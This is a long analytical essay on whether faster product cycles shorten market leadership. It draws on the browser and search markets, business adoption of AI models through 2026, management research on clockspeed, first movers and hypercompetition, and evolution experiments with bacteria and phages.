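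Firefox's decline suggests that release speed alone did not drive Chrome's rise. Firefox moved from about one major version a year to one every six weeks in 2011, but its share fell from around 30% to under 5%. Chrome had advantages that Firefox lacked, such as advertising on Google's search page and being the default browser on most Android phones. Antitrust action probably explains little of Chrome's rise. From 2010 Microsoft had to offer European Windows users a choice of browsers, but Chrome also grew quickly in countries without that rule.

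Internet Explorer led the browser market for about fourteen years, and Chrome has now led for about as long. Microsoft released six major versions of Internet Explorer during its lead, while Google has released more than 120 of Chrome. Measured in product cycles, Chrome's lead has lasted about twenty times as long, but each version changes much less. Frequent updates may have helped Google avoid Microsoft's mistake of letting a leading browser become outdated, but they have not made the market leader change more often.

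### Search engines

Google has led web search since the early 2000s while changing its product many times a day. For 2023, it reported 4,781 changes to its search engine and nearly 17,000 experiments on live traffic, in which some users saw altered results. Stockfish's volunteers can generate as many test games as their computers allow, but these experiments need real users, so the market leader can run more of them.

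In 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google collects in 13 months. Extra data helps most with unusual searches, which a small search engine rarely receives.

Judge Amit Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine, but ruled that it had also protected its monopoly illegally through exclusive contracts. Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021, and the contracts covered browsers and devices that handled about half of American searches. Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. Google had also studied the effect of making its results considerably worse, and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. In 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts and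 ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but he let it keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement.

An experiment by Hunt Allcott and several co-authors (2025) suggests that quality, habit and defaults all affect which search engine people use. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. A third of the Google users they paid to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep using it. When they changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back. The researchers estimated that access to Google's data would improve Bing's results but have little effect on its market share. Many people had apparently not noticed how good Bing was, and improving it more often would not have helped much if nobody tried it.

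### What businesses pay for

Among consumers, the market leader in AI services has changed less often than the technical leader, even though these services are easier to replace than a spreadsheet full of macros and a model's answers don't improve just because a colleague uses it too. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini. ChatGPT was still ahead in February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026).

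Ramp, which handles expenses for more than 70,000 American businesses, tracks how many of them pay each AI developer. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* showed OpenAI far ahead in October 2025. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* showed Anthropic gaining by January, and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic took first place in April. Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), gives the latest figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

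| Month | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |

(Ramp changed its method in June 2026, as Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.)

When Anthropic first passed OpenAI in this count, the lead on Epoch AI's capability index had already moved between labs eight times and was back with OpenAI. Businesses seem to have responded to something more specific than general capability, since Axios attributes part of Anthropic's growth to its programming product, which became very popular early in the year.

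Anthropic's revenue also grew more slowly while it led Epoch AI's index. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue grew by almost 150% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third. Claude Fable 5 and its successor led the index for most of the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models had become less attractive in practice, and mentions concerns about data retention with Fable and the poor reception of several Opus models. October was the first full month after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the index. Kharazian found that business spending on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, rose only slightly more for OpenAI that month than for Anthropic, by 2.1% compared with 0.5%.

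Many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026, 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and 16% of all businesses paid both, twice as many as a year earlier. The October figures imply that the share paying both had reached at least 28%, because only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. Ramp also found that each company lost about 4% of its customers a month, so Anthropic had grown mainly by becoming a second supplier. A company losing 4% a month would lose about 39% of its customers within a year, which is high for business software.

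Ramp's customers include an unusually large number of technology companies, and its figures leave out free use. The Information reports that Google includes Gemini in its Workspace office software by default, so the figures probably also miss many people who use Google's models at work. They also count every business equally, regardless of how much it spends. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, so a few large customers could change the market leader by revenue without changing the table much.

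### Where developers send their traffic

Developers who build AI into their own products can change models more easily than most office workers. Many use OpenRouter, which gives them access to hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the most popular model on OpenRouter usually stayed first for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of the traffic, and none of them had existed that February.

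Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for most of that year but never came first on OpenRouter, perhaps because many of its customers bought directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), and its users are mostly young technology companies.

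*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of a new model usually levels off within weeks. Much of that use may come from the same developer's older model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models barely lost any traffic. Demirer and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 also grew without immediately taking much traffic from rivals. A lab whose traffic holds steady can still lose market share when total traffic grows.

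Some developers keep using an old model even though OpenRouter makes it easy to switch. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a replacement may be expensive, or that developers have designed their products around one model's behavior. They may also prefer the old model for their task. If a lab releases a new model every two months, many of its customers may therefore skip several versions.

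Cheap models replace each other much faster. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a service that connects developers to many models. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens on that service rose from under 1% to 17% in one month, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of tokens in July 2026. Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times as much as the average for other labs.

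Open-weight models have gained traffic quickly but unevenly. Their share of traffic on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. By mid-2026, they had 69% of the traffic that OpenRouter attributed to named models (Tunguz, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, 2026). Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that customers still paid for closed models when mistakes would be expensive, and used open ones for large amounts of less valuable work. Open models remain rare among businesses that use Ramp; Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) estimates that at most 3.6% of them used open models in August 2026.

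A business can use several models and still depend on one supplier. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of businesses using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these businesses still sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model, and nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. Larger users spread their work across more models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume applications used more than 30 on average, and that developers showed no loyalty to particular makers of open models.

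AI companies now have strong reasons to make it harder for customers to leave. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid based on use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $475 billion on future computing services, and it owes much of that even if its customers leave. It has started offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These customers have to keep paying Anthropic even if a rival releases a better model a month later.

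## Comparisons across many industries

Chip makers, browser companies and AI labs differ in many ways besides how fast they iterate, so a few industry histories aren't enough to isolate the effect of speed. Researchers have also compared large numbers of industries. Some asked whether leaders lose their position sooner in faster industries, and others asked whether leaders stay ahead for less time as business in general has sped up.

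### Industry clockspeed

Charles Fine, a management professor at MIT, stated most directly that speed makes leads brief. He called an industry's pace of change its clockspeed. Publishers Weekly's review of his 1998 book, *Clockspeed*, quotes his hypothesis that "the faster the clockspeed, the more temporary the advantage".

Fine (1996), in *Industry Clockspeed and Competency Chain Design*, suggested several measures of an industry's pace, including how quickly factory equipment becomes obsolete and how often companies launch products. Intel expected a billion-dollar chip plant to be obsolete in four years, while Ford still ran productive plants that were twenty years old. Boeing launched slightly fewer than two major airliners per decade, and Disney aimed for one big animated film a year.

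The essay assumes that every advantage is temporary and does not compare how long leaders lasted. Intel fits the hypothesis poorly, since it led the market for PC processors for decades. The hypothesis could also be true if leadership is measured in years but false if it is measured in generations of products or plants. If leaders last four generations of plants on average, that is 16 years at Intel's pace and 80 years at Ford's. A leader that lasted 30 years at Intel's pace would have survived seven and a half generations, so by that measure it would have been harder to dislodge than the average leader at Ford's pace.

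Speed may also vary within an industry. Fine pointed out that an airliner combines a body, engines and electronics that all change at different rates, and that an industry may slow down as it matures. Progress also comes in bursts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million records of electronic components and examined 29 measures of performance in detail. When the best components improved substantially, 78% of those improvements were over within a single year. Followers could therefore have very different opportunities in two industries with the same average speed if progress is steady in one and sudden in the other.

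Mendelson and Pillai (1999) made the best-known attempt to measure clockspeed, using data from the electronics industry. Their measure combined the share of sales that came from new products, the length of product life cycles and the rate at which the prices of materials fell. In faster parts of the industry, companies developed products more quickly, stabilized production sooner and reorganized more often. Mendelson and Pillai did not study how long leaders last, so they did not test Fine's hypothesis.

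### First movers

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools taught that a company should enter a market first because it could then lock in customers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, argued that the value of being first depends on the pace of the technology and the pace of the market. Zawya's *First-mover truths* (2005) gives the expected result for each combination of the two.

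| Technology changes | Market grows | Likely advantage for the first mover |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Slowly | Long-lasting |
| Slowly | Quickly | Short, unless the company has a strong brand and other resources |
| Quickly | Slowly | Little at first, and lasting only for a company that can afford years of losses |
| Quickly | Quickly | Brief at best |

Fast technical change makes some of the first mover's knowledge obsolete, and fast market growth brings in many customers who have no ties to the first mover, often more than it can serve. Hoover had time to build a dominant position in vacuum cleaners because fewer than 5% of households had bought one by 1930. The market for Sony's Walkman grew quickly, but the basic design stayed stable, and Sony still had almost half the market after ten years. Netscape faced rapid change in both technology and demand and soon lost its lead, although Microsoft's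 control of distribution also contributed.

Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, tested the theory on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries from 1998 to 2008. The operators' markets grew at very different rates, and all of them went through the same change from second-generation to third-generation (3G) networks. The arrival of 3G reduced the first movers' advantage in both market share and profit. Faster market growth reduced only their advantage in market share, and not by much. An increase of one standard deviation in growth cut it by about a sixth.

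The first movers' profits before interest, tax and depreciation rose from 37% of sales at the start of the period to 39% at the end, while the followers' rose from 4% to 28%. Some of this catching up would probably have happened without 3G, because many followers were new companies that had not yet attracted enough customers to cover their costs. Since 3G was also a single change of method, the study is better evidence that such changes weaken early leaders than that faster routine iteration does.

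Many studies of first movers count only the companies that survived long enough to appear in the data. If half of all pioneers fail and the rest have an average market share of 20%, the true average for pioneers is only 10%. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis avoided this problem in 1993 by using historical records of 500 brands in 50 product categories. Blank (2010), in *Why Pioneers Have Arrows In Their Backs*, reports that almost half of the pioneers in their sample failed, and that the early market leaders with the best long-term results entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Results also depend on the definition of a first mover, and *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) notes that studies often count several companies as first movers in the same market.

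A first mover's success may also depend on its later competitors. *A Theory of Market Pioneers, Dynamic Capabilities and Industry Evolution* (Mitchell and Skrzypacz, 2014) presents a model in which pioneers can earn high returns just because newcomers find it expensive to follow them. If experience as a pioneer lowers a company's fixed cost of innovation, the company earns more per year but loses its position sooner, because newcomers compete harder to gain the same experience.

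### Time until the first imitator

Rivals now imitate new products much sooner than they did a century ago. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort studied 46 important products introduced between 1887 and 1986. The average time before a competitor entered the market fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in the early 1980s.

Poletti, Engelland and Ling's *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times* extended the record with 630 products announced in the Wall Street Journal from 1985 to 2004. The first company's average lead over the second fell from 377 days to 171, while the second company's lead over the third fell only from 108 days to 103. The time needed to copy a product may therefore be approaching a minimum, at least for the third company to enter.

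The 377 days in 1985 were far below the 3.4 years that Agarwal and Gort had found for the years just before, mainly because the two samples differ. Poletti and colleagues included many foods and household cleaners, which are relatively quick to develop, and left out drugs and cars. The averages also exclude the third of their products that attracted no imitator during the study. Products launched near the end of the study had less time to attract one. If the search for imitators stopped at the end of 2004, a product launched that July could have had a recorded lead of six months at most. This would exaggerate the fall in the last year or two, but the average had already dropped below a year by 1993.

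Shorter delays before imitation do not necessarily mean more changes of leader. An imitator may launch quickly but make a worse product or sell less than the first mover. If product cycles shortened in proportion to the delays, the first mover's lead stayed the same when measured in cycles.

### The dispute over hypercompetition

In the 1990s many management scholars came to believe that companies could no longer hold an advantage for long. Richard D'Aveni named this condition hypercompetition in 1994. He attributed it partly to shorter product cycles, but also to deregulation, global trade and weaker antitrust enforcement.

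McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2003), in *Same as It Ever Was*, use an example to explain why faster decisions should make success less stable. Suppose 100 businesses each choose a technology every five years, and 80% of choices leave a business's performance unchanged. After ten years and two choices, 64 businesses have performed steadily. If they choose every year instead, only about 11 have performed steadily. To keep the number at 64, almost 96% of the yearly choices would have to leave performance unchanged.

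In a 2002 paper, Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli sorted 6,772 companies in 40 industries into groups with clearly different performance, using overlapping five-year periods. Only about 5% of the companies stayed in the top group for ten years or more. In *Schumpeter's ghost*, they then examined how this had changed in two large samples, and concluded that competitive advantages had become significantly harder to sustain.

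The PNR's *Is Hypercompetition Making the Best of Times Shorter?* (2017), a summary of the 2005 paper, reports that the change was not confined to high-technology industries. This weakens the case that faster technology was the cause, because the effect should then have been strongest where technology moved fastest. The summary adds that managers responded by linking a series of short advantages. OpenAI did much the same with its successive leading models.

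McNamara and colleagues found no lasting trend in how well businesses hold on to unusually high profitability. They used 114,191 yearly results from the separate businesses of listed American companies between 1978 and 1997, and measured profitability by return on assets (profit as a share of what a business owns). An unusually profitable business kept about 67% of its extra profitability from one year to the next. At that rate, a return 10 percentage points above average shrinks to 1.4 points above in five years. Allowing for sampling error, that share changed by less than 2 percentage points over the whole period.

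They also estimated how much of the variation in returns came from stable differences, as opposed to temporary ones.

| Source of stable differences | 1978–1981 | 1985–1988 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10.7% | 12.2% | 3.5% |
| Parent company | 0.0% | 10.8% | 20.0% |
| The business itself | 60.6% | 40.7% | 44.6% |
| Total | 71.3% | 63.7% | 68.1% |

Performance became less stable in the mid-1980s and then largely recovered. McNamara and colleagues suspect that deregulation and freer trade caused the instability, which would make it poor evidence about product cycles. Within the totals, there was a large shift between 1978 and the 1990s, as a business's own lasting strengths came to matter less and those of its parent company came to matter more. But the estimates may not separate the two well, because many parent companies had only one business.

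### Why similar data gave different answers

Using similar American company accounts, Wiggins and Ruefli measured how long the best companies stayed at the top, while McNamara and colleagues measured how quickly unusually high or low profits returned to normal across all businesses. A small change in top performers' yearly chance of staying at the top can greatly change how many remain there for long. If the chance is 90% each year, 35% of top performers will still be there after ten years. If it falls to 85%, only 20% will. The same change among top performers might hardly affect an average over thousands of ordinary businesses.

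McNamara and colleagues also blame timing. A study that ended in the late 1980s would have recorded the rise in instability but missed the recovery, and much of the early literature on hypercompetition used data from before the early 1990s. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Wiggins and Ruefli's data continued into the late 1990s, while Gary Castrogiovanni's study of 88 manufacturing industries ended in 1992 and found no increase in volatility.

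Changes in the sample may also have contributed. The number of companies in McNamara and colleagues' data rose from 3,581 in the first four years to 6,691 in the last four. If the newcomers were younger and riskier than the companies already in the sample, average persistence could fall even if no company's position became less secure.

Closures could have the opposite effect, because the persistence figures may miss some of the most sudden losses of advantage. Measuring how much profitability carries over requires results for two years in a row, so a business that collapses after the first year drops out of the calculation. The share of businesses that left their industry each year rose from 6% in 1978 to about 15% in the mid- to late 1980s, then fell, but returned to 15% in the final year.

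Later evidence from Denmark is closer to McNamara and colleagues' result. Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021) followed 266 companies in seven industries from 1980 to 2017. Unusual profits lasted about as long at the end of the period as at the beginning, and volatility changed only in the 1980s, though the companies became slightly less likely to survive.

People may expect their own time to be the most turbulent because past events look more orderly once everyone knows how they turned out. McNamara and colleagues quote management writers from the 1930s, 1950s and 1970s who all thought change had become unusually fast.

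### Concentrated markets with changing leaders

The spreadsheet and browser markets were both close to winner-take-all, yet their leaders still changed. Four companies could also keep roughly equal shares of a market for twenty years without changing rank.

In *Investing in the IT That Makes a Competitive Difference* (2008), Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson found that concentration and turnover rose together. They used data from the 1960s to 2005 to compare listed American companies in industries that spent heavily on information technology with those in industries that spent less. From the mid-1990s, sales in the high-spending industries became more concentrated in a few companies. Companies also moved up and down the sales rankings more from year to year, and the gap in profit margins between the best and worst performers widened.

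They think software caused this by letting companies copy their own improvements faster. When the pharmacy chain CVS found a better way to handle prescriptions, it could build the procedure into its computer system and use it in thousands of stores. A rival with a better idea could expand just as quickly, so a company could make large gains and still be overtaken quickly. But industries that spent a lot on technology may have differed in other ways, and small companies overtaking one another can raise this measure of turnover even if the leader stays the same.

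Sutton's chance benchmark suggests a better way to compare fast and slow industries. He built it from each industry's own history, so a fast industry would not count as unusually unstable just because its market shares moved more each year. The studies of clockspeed and hypercompetition did not adjust for this.

### Fewer displaced leaders since 2000

*Declining Industrial Disruption* (2020), by James Bessen, Erich Denk and colleagues, measured how often US companies fell out of the top four in their industry by sales. The risk rose for several decades after 1970 and then dropped sharply after 2000. This measure is closer to turnover than most of the others, although a company can lose first place without leaving the top four.

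The decline was associated with the leading companies' spending on software and other intangible assets, which rose steeply around 2000. Much of this software was for a company's own use, so rivals could not buy it. So the technology that McAfee and Brynjolfsson linked to turbulence may later have protected the companies that had used it best. The two results could also both be true for the early 2000s if companies further down the rankings changed places more often while the top four became safer.

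Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates looked for a common cause of this and several related trends, including higher profits, fewer new companies and a wider productivity gap between leaders and followers. In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), they fitted a model of competing leaders and followers to US data and compared four explanations: lower company taxes, higher research subsidies, higher entry costs and slower diffusion of knowledge. Slower diffusion, which corresponds to a lower copying rate in the gap equation, fitted the trends best.

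Akcigit and Ates inferred the slowdown from its effects. The slowdown also seems to conflict with Poletti and colleagues' finding of shorter delays before imitators arrived. But launching a rival product is much easier than matching the leader's productivity, so imitators could have started entering markets sooner while falling further behind the leader in productivity.

Economists still disagree about whether American markets have become less competitive. ITIF's *Evidence Does Not Suggest Competition Has Declined and Antitrust Policies Need Overhaul* (2024) reports that average concentration rose by only one percentage point from 2002 to 2017, and that the most concentrated industries became less so. ITIF is a think tank that campaigns against a broad tightening of antitrust policy. Its *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026) summarizes a review by Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, who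 argue that economy-wide averages reveal little about competition in particular markets. Their criticism applies less to Bessen and colleagues, who tracked which companies were on top, than to studies that measured only how large the top companies were.

Leaders may also last longer because they introduce more of the new methods themselves. In *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000), Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis examined 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Newcomers introduced most of those from before the Second World War, but established companies introduced most of the later ones. Chandy and Tellis recorded who introduced each product, not who led the market afterward, so an established company could still have lost first place to a later entrant.

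### Reverse causation and profits

Even if leaders changed more often in faster industries, speed might not be the reason. Insecure leadership may cause fast iteration, since a company may release products more often when a rival is close behind and slow down once it feels safe, as Microsoft did with Internet Explorer. *New-Product Strategy and Industry Clockspeed* presents a model in which companies do best by launching products more often when their industry moves faster. A change of method can also increase both speed and turnover, by giving every company new things to try and making the leader's experience less useful.

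To separate these effects, researchers would need an outside event that shortened product cycles in some industries but not in similar ones. Gomez and colleagues came closest to this, because no single operator chose when 3G would become available. But 3G changed what the operators sold, and nothing in the study shortened their product cycles without also changing the technology.

Most of the long-run studies also measure profits or sales instead of technical performance, and a fast-moving company can look worse by those measures while its product improves. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets earns $20 million a year, then spends an extra $8 million on research. Its return on assets falls from 20% to 12% that year, although the research may put it further ahead of its rivals.

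Customers often don't need the best product either. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's data, typically only about 1.5% of component listings performed at least three-quarters as well as the best ones. Listings don't measure sales, but sellers would be unlikely to keep so many weaker components in their catalogs if nobody wanted them. A company that sells mostly cheap, adequate parts could keep its profits while the technical leader changed several times, and a study of profits would record a single long advantage.

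## Biological arms races and evolution experiments

Economists can't rerun an industry's history with shorter product cycles, but biologists can do something similar with bacteria. They can start dozens of populations from the same ancestor, let them evolve for hundreds of generations in a few months, and freeze samples so that a strain can later compete against its own descendants.

### Generations and leads

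In biology, a generation corresponds to a product cycle. Mutations create new variants, and the variants that leave the most offspring become more common. The analogy is loose because most generations bring no useful change.

What counts as a lead depends on who is racing. Between predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, one side's gain is the other's loss. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) measures a lead by the share of attacks that succeed. Predators are ahead when the share is above 50%, prey are ahead when it is below 50%, and neither is ahead at 50%.

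Two strains of bacteria that live on the same food are more like companies that sell similar products. One strain can lead in fitness (how fast it grows when the two compete directly), which corresponds to a technical lead, or in numbers, which corresponds to a market lead. In a flask, a lead in fitness automatically becomes a lead in numbers, whereas a product that is 1% better might not win any customers. At almost seven generations a day, a strain that grows 1% faster will go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 200 days.

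### The Red Queen

The American biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973, naming it after a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. He inferred from fossils that a group of species was as likely to die out after a long existence as after a short one. He explained this by arguing that a species' enemies and competitors keep evolving too, so they soon match each improvement and no species gains a lasting advantage.

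In Van Valen's pattern, surviving longer doesn't make a group any safer, which is the opposite of entrenchment. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that later researchers questioned the fossil evidence, but it cites many living examples of enemies that keep adapting to each other. The idea has also spread to economics. Management researchers used it to explain why small disk-drive makers grew stronger after years of competition, and Deng and colleagues connect it to contests in which resets stop a lead from accumulating.

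Competitors are less likely than enemies to keep such a race going. Brockhurst and colleagues explain that competing species tend to diverge, which weakens the competition between them. AI labs may also specialize, as Anthropic did with programming, and each could then keep a long lead in its own area.

A race can also end by chance. Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues (2013), in *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen*, found that the endless cycles in earlier models of hosts and parasites depended on populations being infinite or constant in size. When they let population sizes vary and added chance, the cycles soon stopped, because a variant that becomes rare can die out before conditions favor it again. Similarly, a company that falls behind can go bankrupt before its next chance to lead.

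### Stakes and speed

The species with more to lose in an arms race might be expected to win it. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life–dinner principle in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). A rabbit runs for its life, while the fox chasing it runs only for its dinner, so evolution should favor faster rabbits more strongly than faster foxes.

McLean and colleagues showed that this reasoning often fails because prey usually outnumber predators. Suppose each predator attacks once a week and half its attacks succeed. Other causes kill 5% of each species a week, and hunger kills another 2% of the predators. With ten prey per predator, selection is stronger on the prey. An animal that lowered the success rate of attacks on it by one percentage point would live about 1% longer, while a predator that raised its own success rate by one point would live about 0.6% longer. With a hundred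 prey per predator, the prey's gain falls to 0.2% because each animal is rarely attacked, while the predator's gain stays at about 0.6%. A large company may likewise respond slowly to a small rival that takes few of its customers.

In a second model, which followed how running speeds evolve, McLean and colleagues found that the species with shorter generations was not always ahead.

*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a simpler game in which speed is a clearer advantage. The game can represent a parasite with two forms, each of which can infect only one of two kinds of host. The host escapes by evolving into the other kind, the parasite follows, and the cycle repeats. If mutations are rare and selection reliably spreads the useful ones, the paper's formula implies that a side that produces mutations twice as fast as the other leads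 two-thirds of the time, because it takes half as long to respond. If both sides produce mutations four times as fast, each still leads for the same share of the time, but each lead lasts only a quarter as long. Leads never grow in this game, because a single mutation is always enough to reverse them.

### When the slower partner gains more

When two species cooperate, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with the larger share of the benefits, as Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) showed in *The Red King Effect*. Biologists call such a partnership a mutualism. In one mutualism, ants protect butterfly larvae in return for a sugary liquid. Both species gain, but each would gain more if the other did most of the work.

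Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, work through an example in which cooperation gives each partner 2 and takes away 1 in total. Generous partners share this loss, and if neither partner is generous, neither gets anything. The table shows what an individual receives.

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Individual is generous | 1.5 | 1 |
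| Individual is selfish | 2 | 0 |

Selfishness is the better strategy if more than two-thirds of the other species is generous, and otherwise generosity is. If half of each species starts out generous, both evolve to be more generous, and the faster one passes two-thirds first. The slower species then does better by being selfish, so it ends up entirely selfish while the faster one ends up entirely generous. If both start at 80% generous, selfishness is the better strategy for both, so the faster species becomes selfish first and gets the larger share.

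If one species evolves far faster than the other and all starting points are equally likely, the slower species gets the larger share from the roughly two-thirds of starting points that lie below the threshold. Larger groups can reverse this. In groups of twenty where one generous member is enough, the threshold falls from two-thirds to about 6%, and the faster species gets the larger share from about 94% of starting points.

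In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare the slower-evolving species to a negotiator whose hands are tied. Because it cannot change quickly, its partner has to adapt to it. This comparison could apply to companies that depend on each other, but it has little bearing on rivals. For example, a phone maker might redesign its product every year around a part that its supplier changes every five years.

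Veller and colleagues also looked at why one population evolves faster than another. The table shows how each cause affects the faster population's success, assuming that partners do badly if they fail to coordinate.

| Cause of faster evolution | Against an enemy, long run | With a partner, short run | With a partner, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Helps | Helps | No effect |
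| More mutations | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Stronger selection | Helps | Helps | Hurts |
| Larger population | Helps | Helps | Hurts |

Shorter generations stop mattering in the long run because the faster population is usually the one that both enters and leaves a new arrangement. If failing to coordinate is less harmful, every effect in the two partner columns reverses. When populations are large and selection is strong, they may take too long to reach the long-run outcome for it to matter.

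Partnerships in nature do not seem to make species evolve slowly. Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, compared the genomes of seven ant species and found faster evolution in the three that depend on a partnership with plants. This does not contradict Bergstrom and Lachmann, whose model is about how partners divide the gains.

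### Bacteria against viruses

Evolving faster does not help a side that has no useful mutations left. Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, can evolve together with their hosts in the laboratory. The review *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that many early races between them ended almost immediately. The bacteria evolved resistance, and the phages sometimes overcame it. The bacteria then evolved resistance that the phages could not overcome, because the bacteria had many ways to alter the surface molecules that phages attach to.

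Other races last much longer, but tests at a single date may not detect them. If bacteria become harder to infect as quickly as phages become better at infecting them, the infection rate stays the same. Researchers therefore thaw frozen samples and test phages from one date against bacteria from earlier and later dates. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* describes these time-shift experiments.

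The results can distinguish an arms race, in which both sides keep getting stronger, from fluctuating selection, in which each side adapts to the other's currently common types and loses its ability to deal with older ones. This table uses invented infection rates to show the difference.

| Bacteria tested against today's phages | Arms race | Fluctuating selection |
|---|---|---|
| From the distant past | 90% | 30% |
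| From the recent past | 70% | 70% |
| From today | 50% | 50% |

The development of the chess engine Stockfish resembles an arms race, because new versions generally beat all the old ones. Under fluctuating selection, by contrast, an old type can succeed again once its enemies have lost their defenses against it.

When phages and bacteria evolve together in the laboratory, they often start in an arms race. In one long experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the arms race later gave way to fluctuating selection. Brockhurst and colleagues attribute the change to the growing fitness penalty of resistance, which made it harder for the bacteria to keep adding more. The review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* reports that this experiment ran for sixty rounds, and that shorter ones often show only the arms race. Faster evolution might simply bring the change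 to fluctuating selection sooner.

The form of coevolution also depends on the environment. In soil, where resistance reduces bacterial fitness more, the same bacteria and phages show fluctuating selection from the start. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution* (Gómez, Ashby and Buckling, 2015), mixing the soil produced an arms race instead. Mixing is thought to expose bacteria to more phages. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that, outside the laboratory, phages on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier.

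Rapid environmental change can slow an arms race by keeping useful mutations from spreading through a population. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* reports this effect in an experiment that moved bacteria and phages back and forth between rich and poor food at different rates.

### A follower with more room to improve

A strain that is less fit than its competitors can still be more likely to win in the long run. In 1988, Richard Lenski started an experiment in which twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have been evolving ever since. For the 2011 paper *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four strains from generation 500 of one population. Two carried mutations that later took over the population, and the other two belonged to lineages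 that died out. At generation 500, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, they would have disappeared in about 350 generations.

To check whether the winners had just been lucky, Woods and colleagues restarted evolution ten times from each strain and ran each replay for 883 generations, a little over four months. The winners' descendants finished about 2.1% fitter on average than the losers'.

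The winners and losers gained mutations at about the same rate. Four of the winners' descendants had 16 new mutations in total, and four of the losers' descendants had 15. But changes to a gene called *spoT* greatly helped the winners and were almost useless to the losers, because of an early mutation that had helped the losers at first. The *spoT* changes appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 replays and none of the losers' 20. A company can similarly take the lead with a design that has less room for improvement than its rival's.

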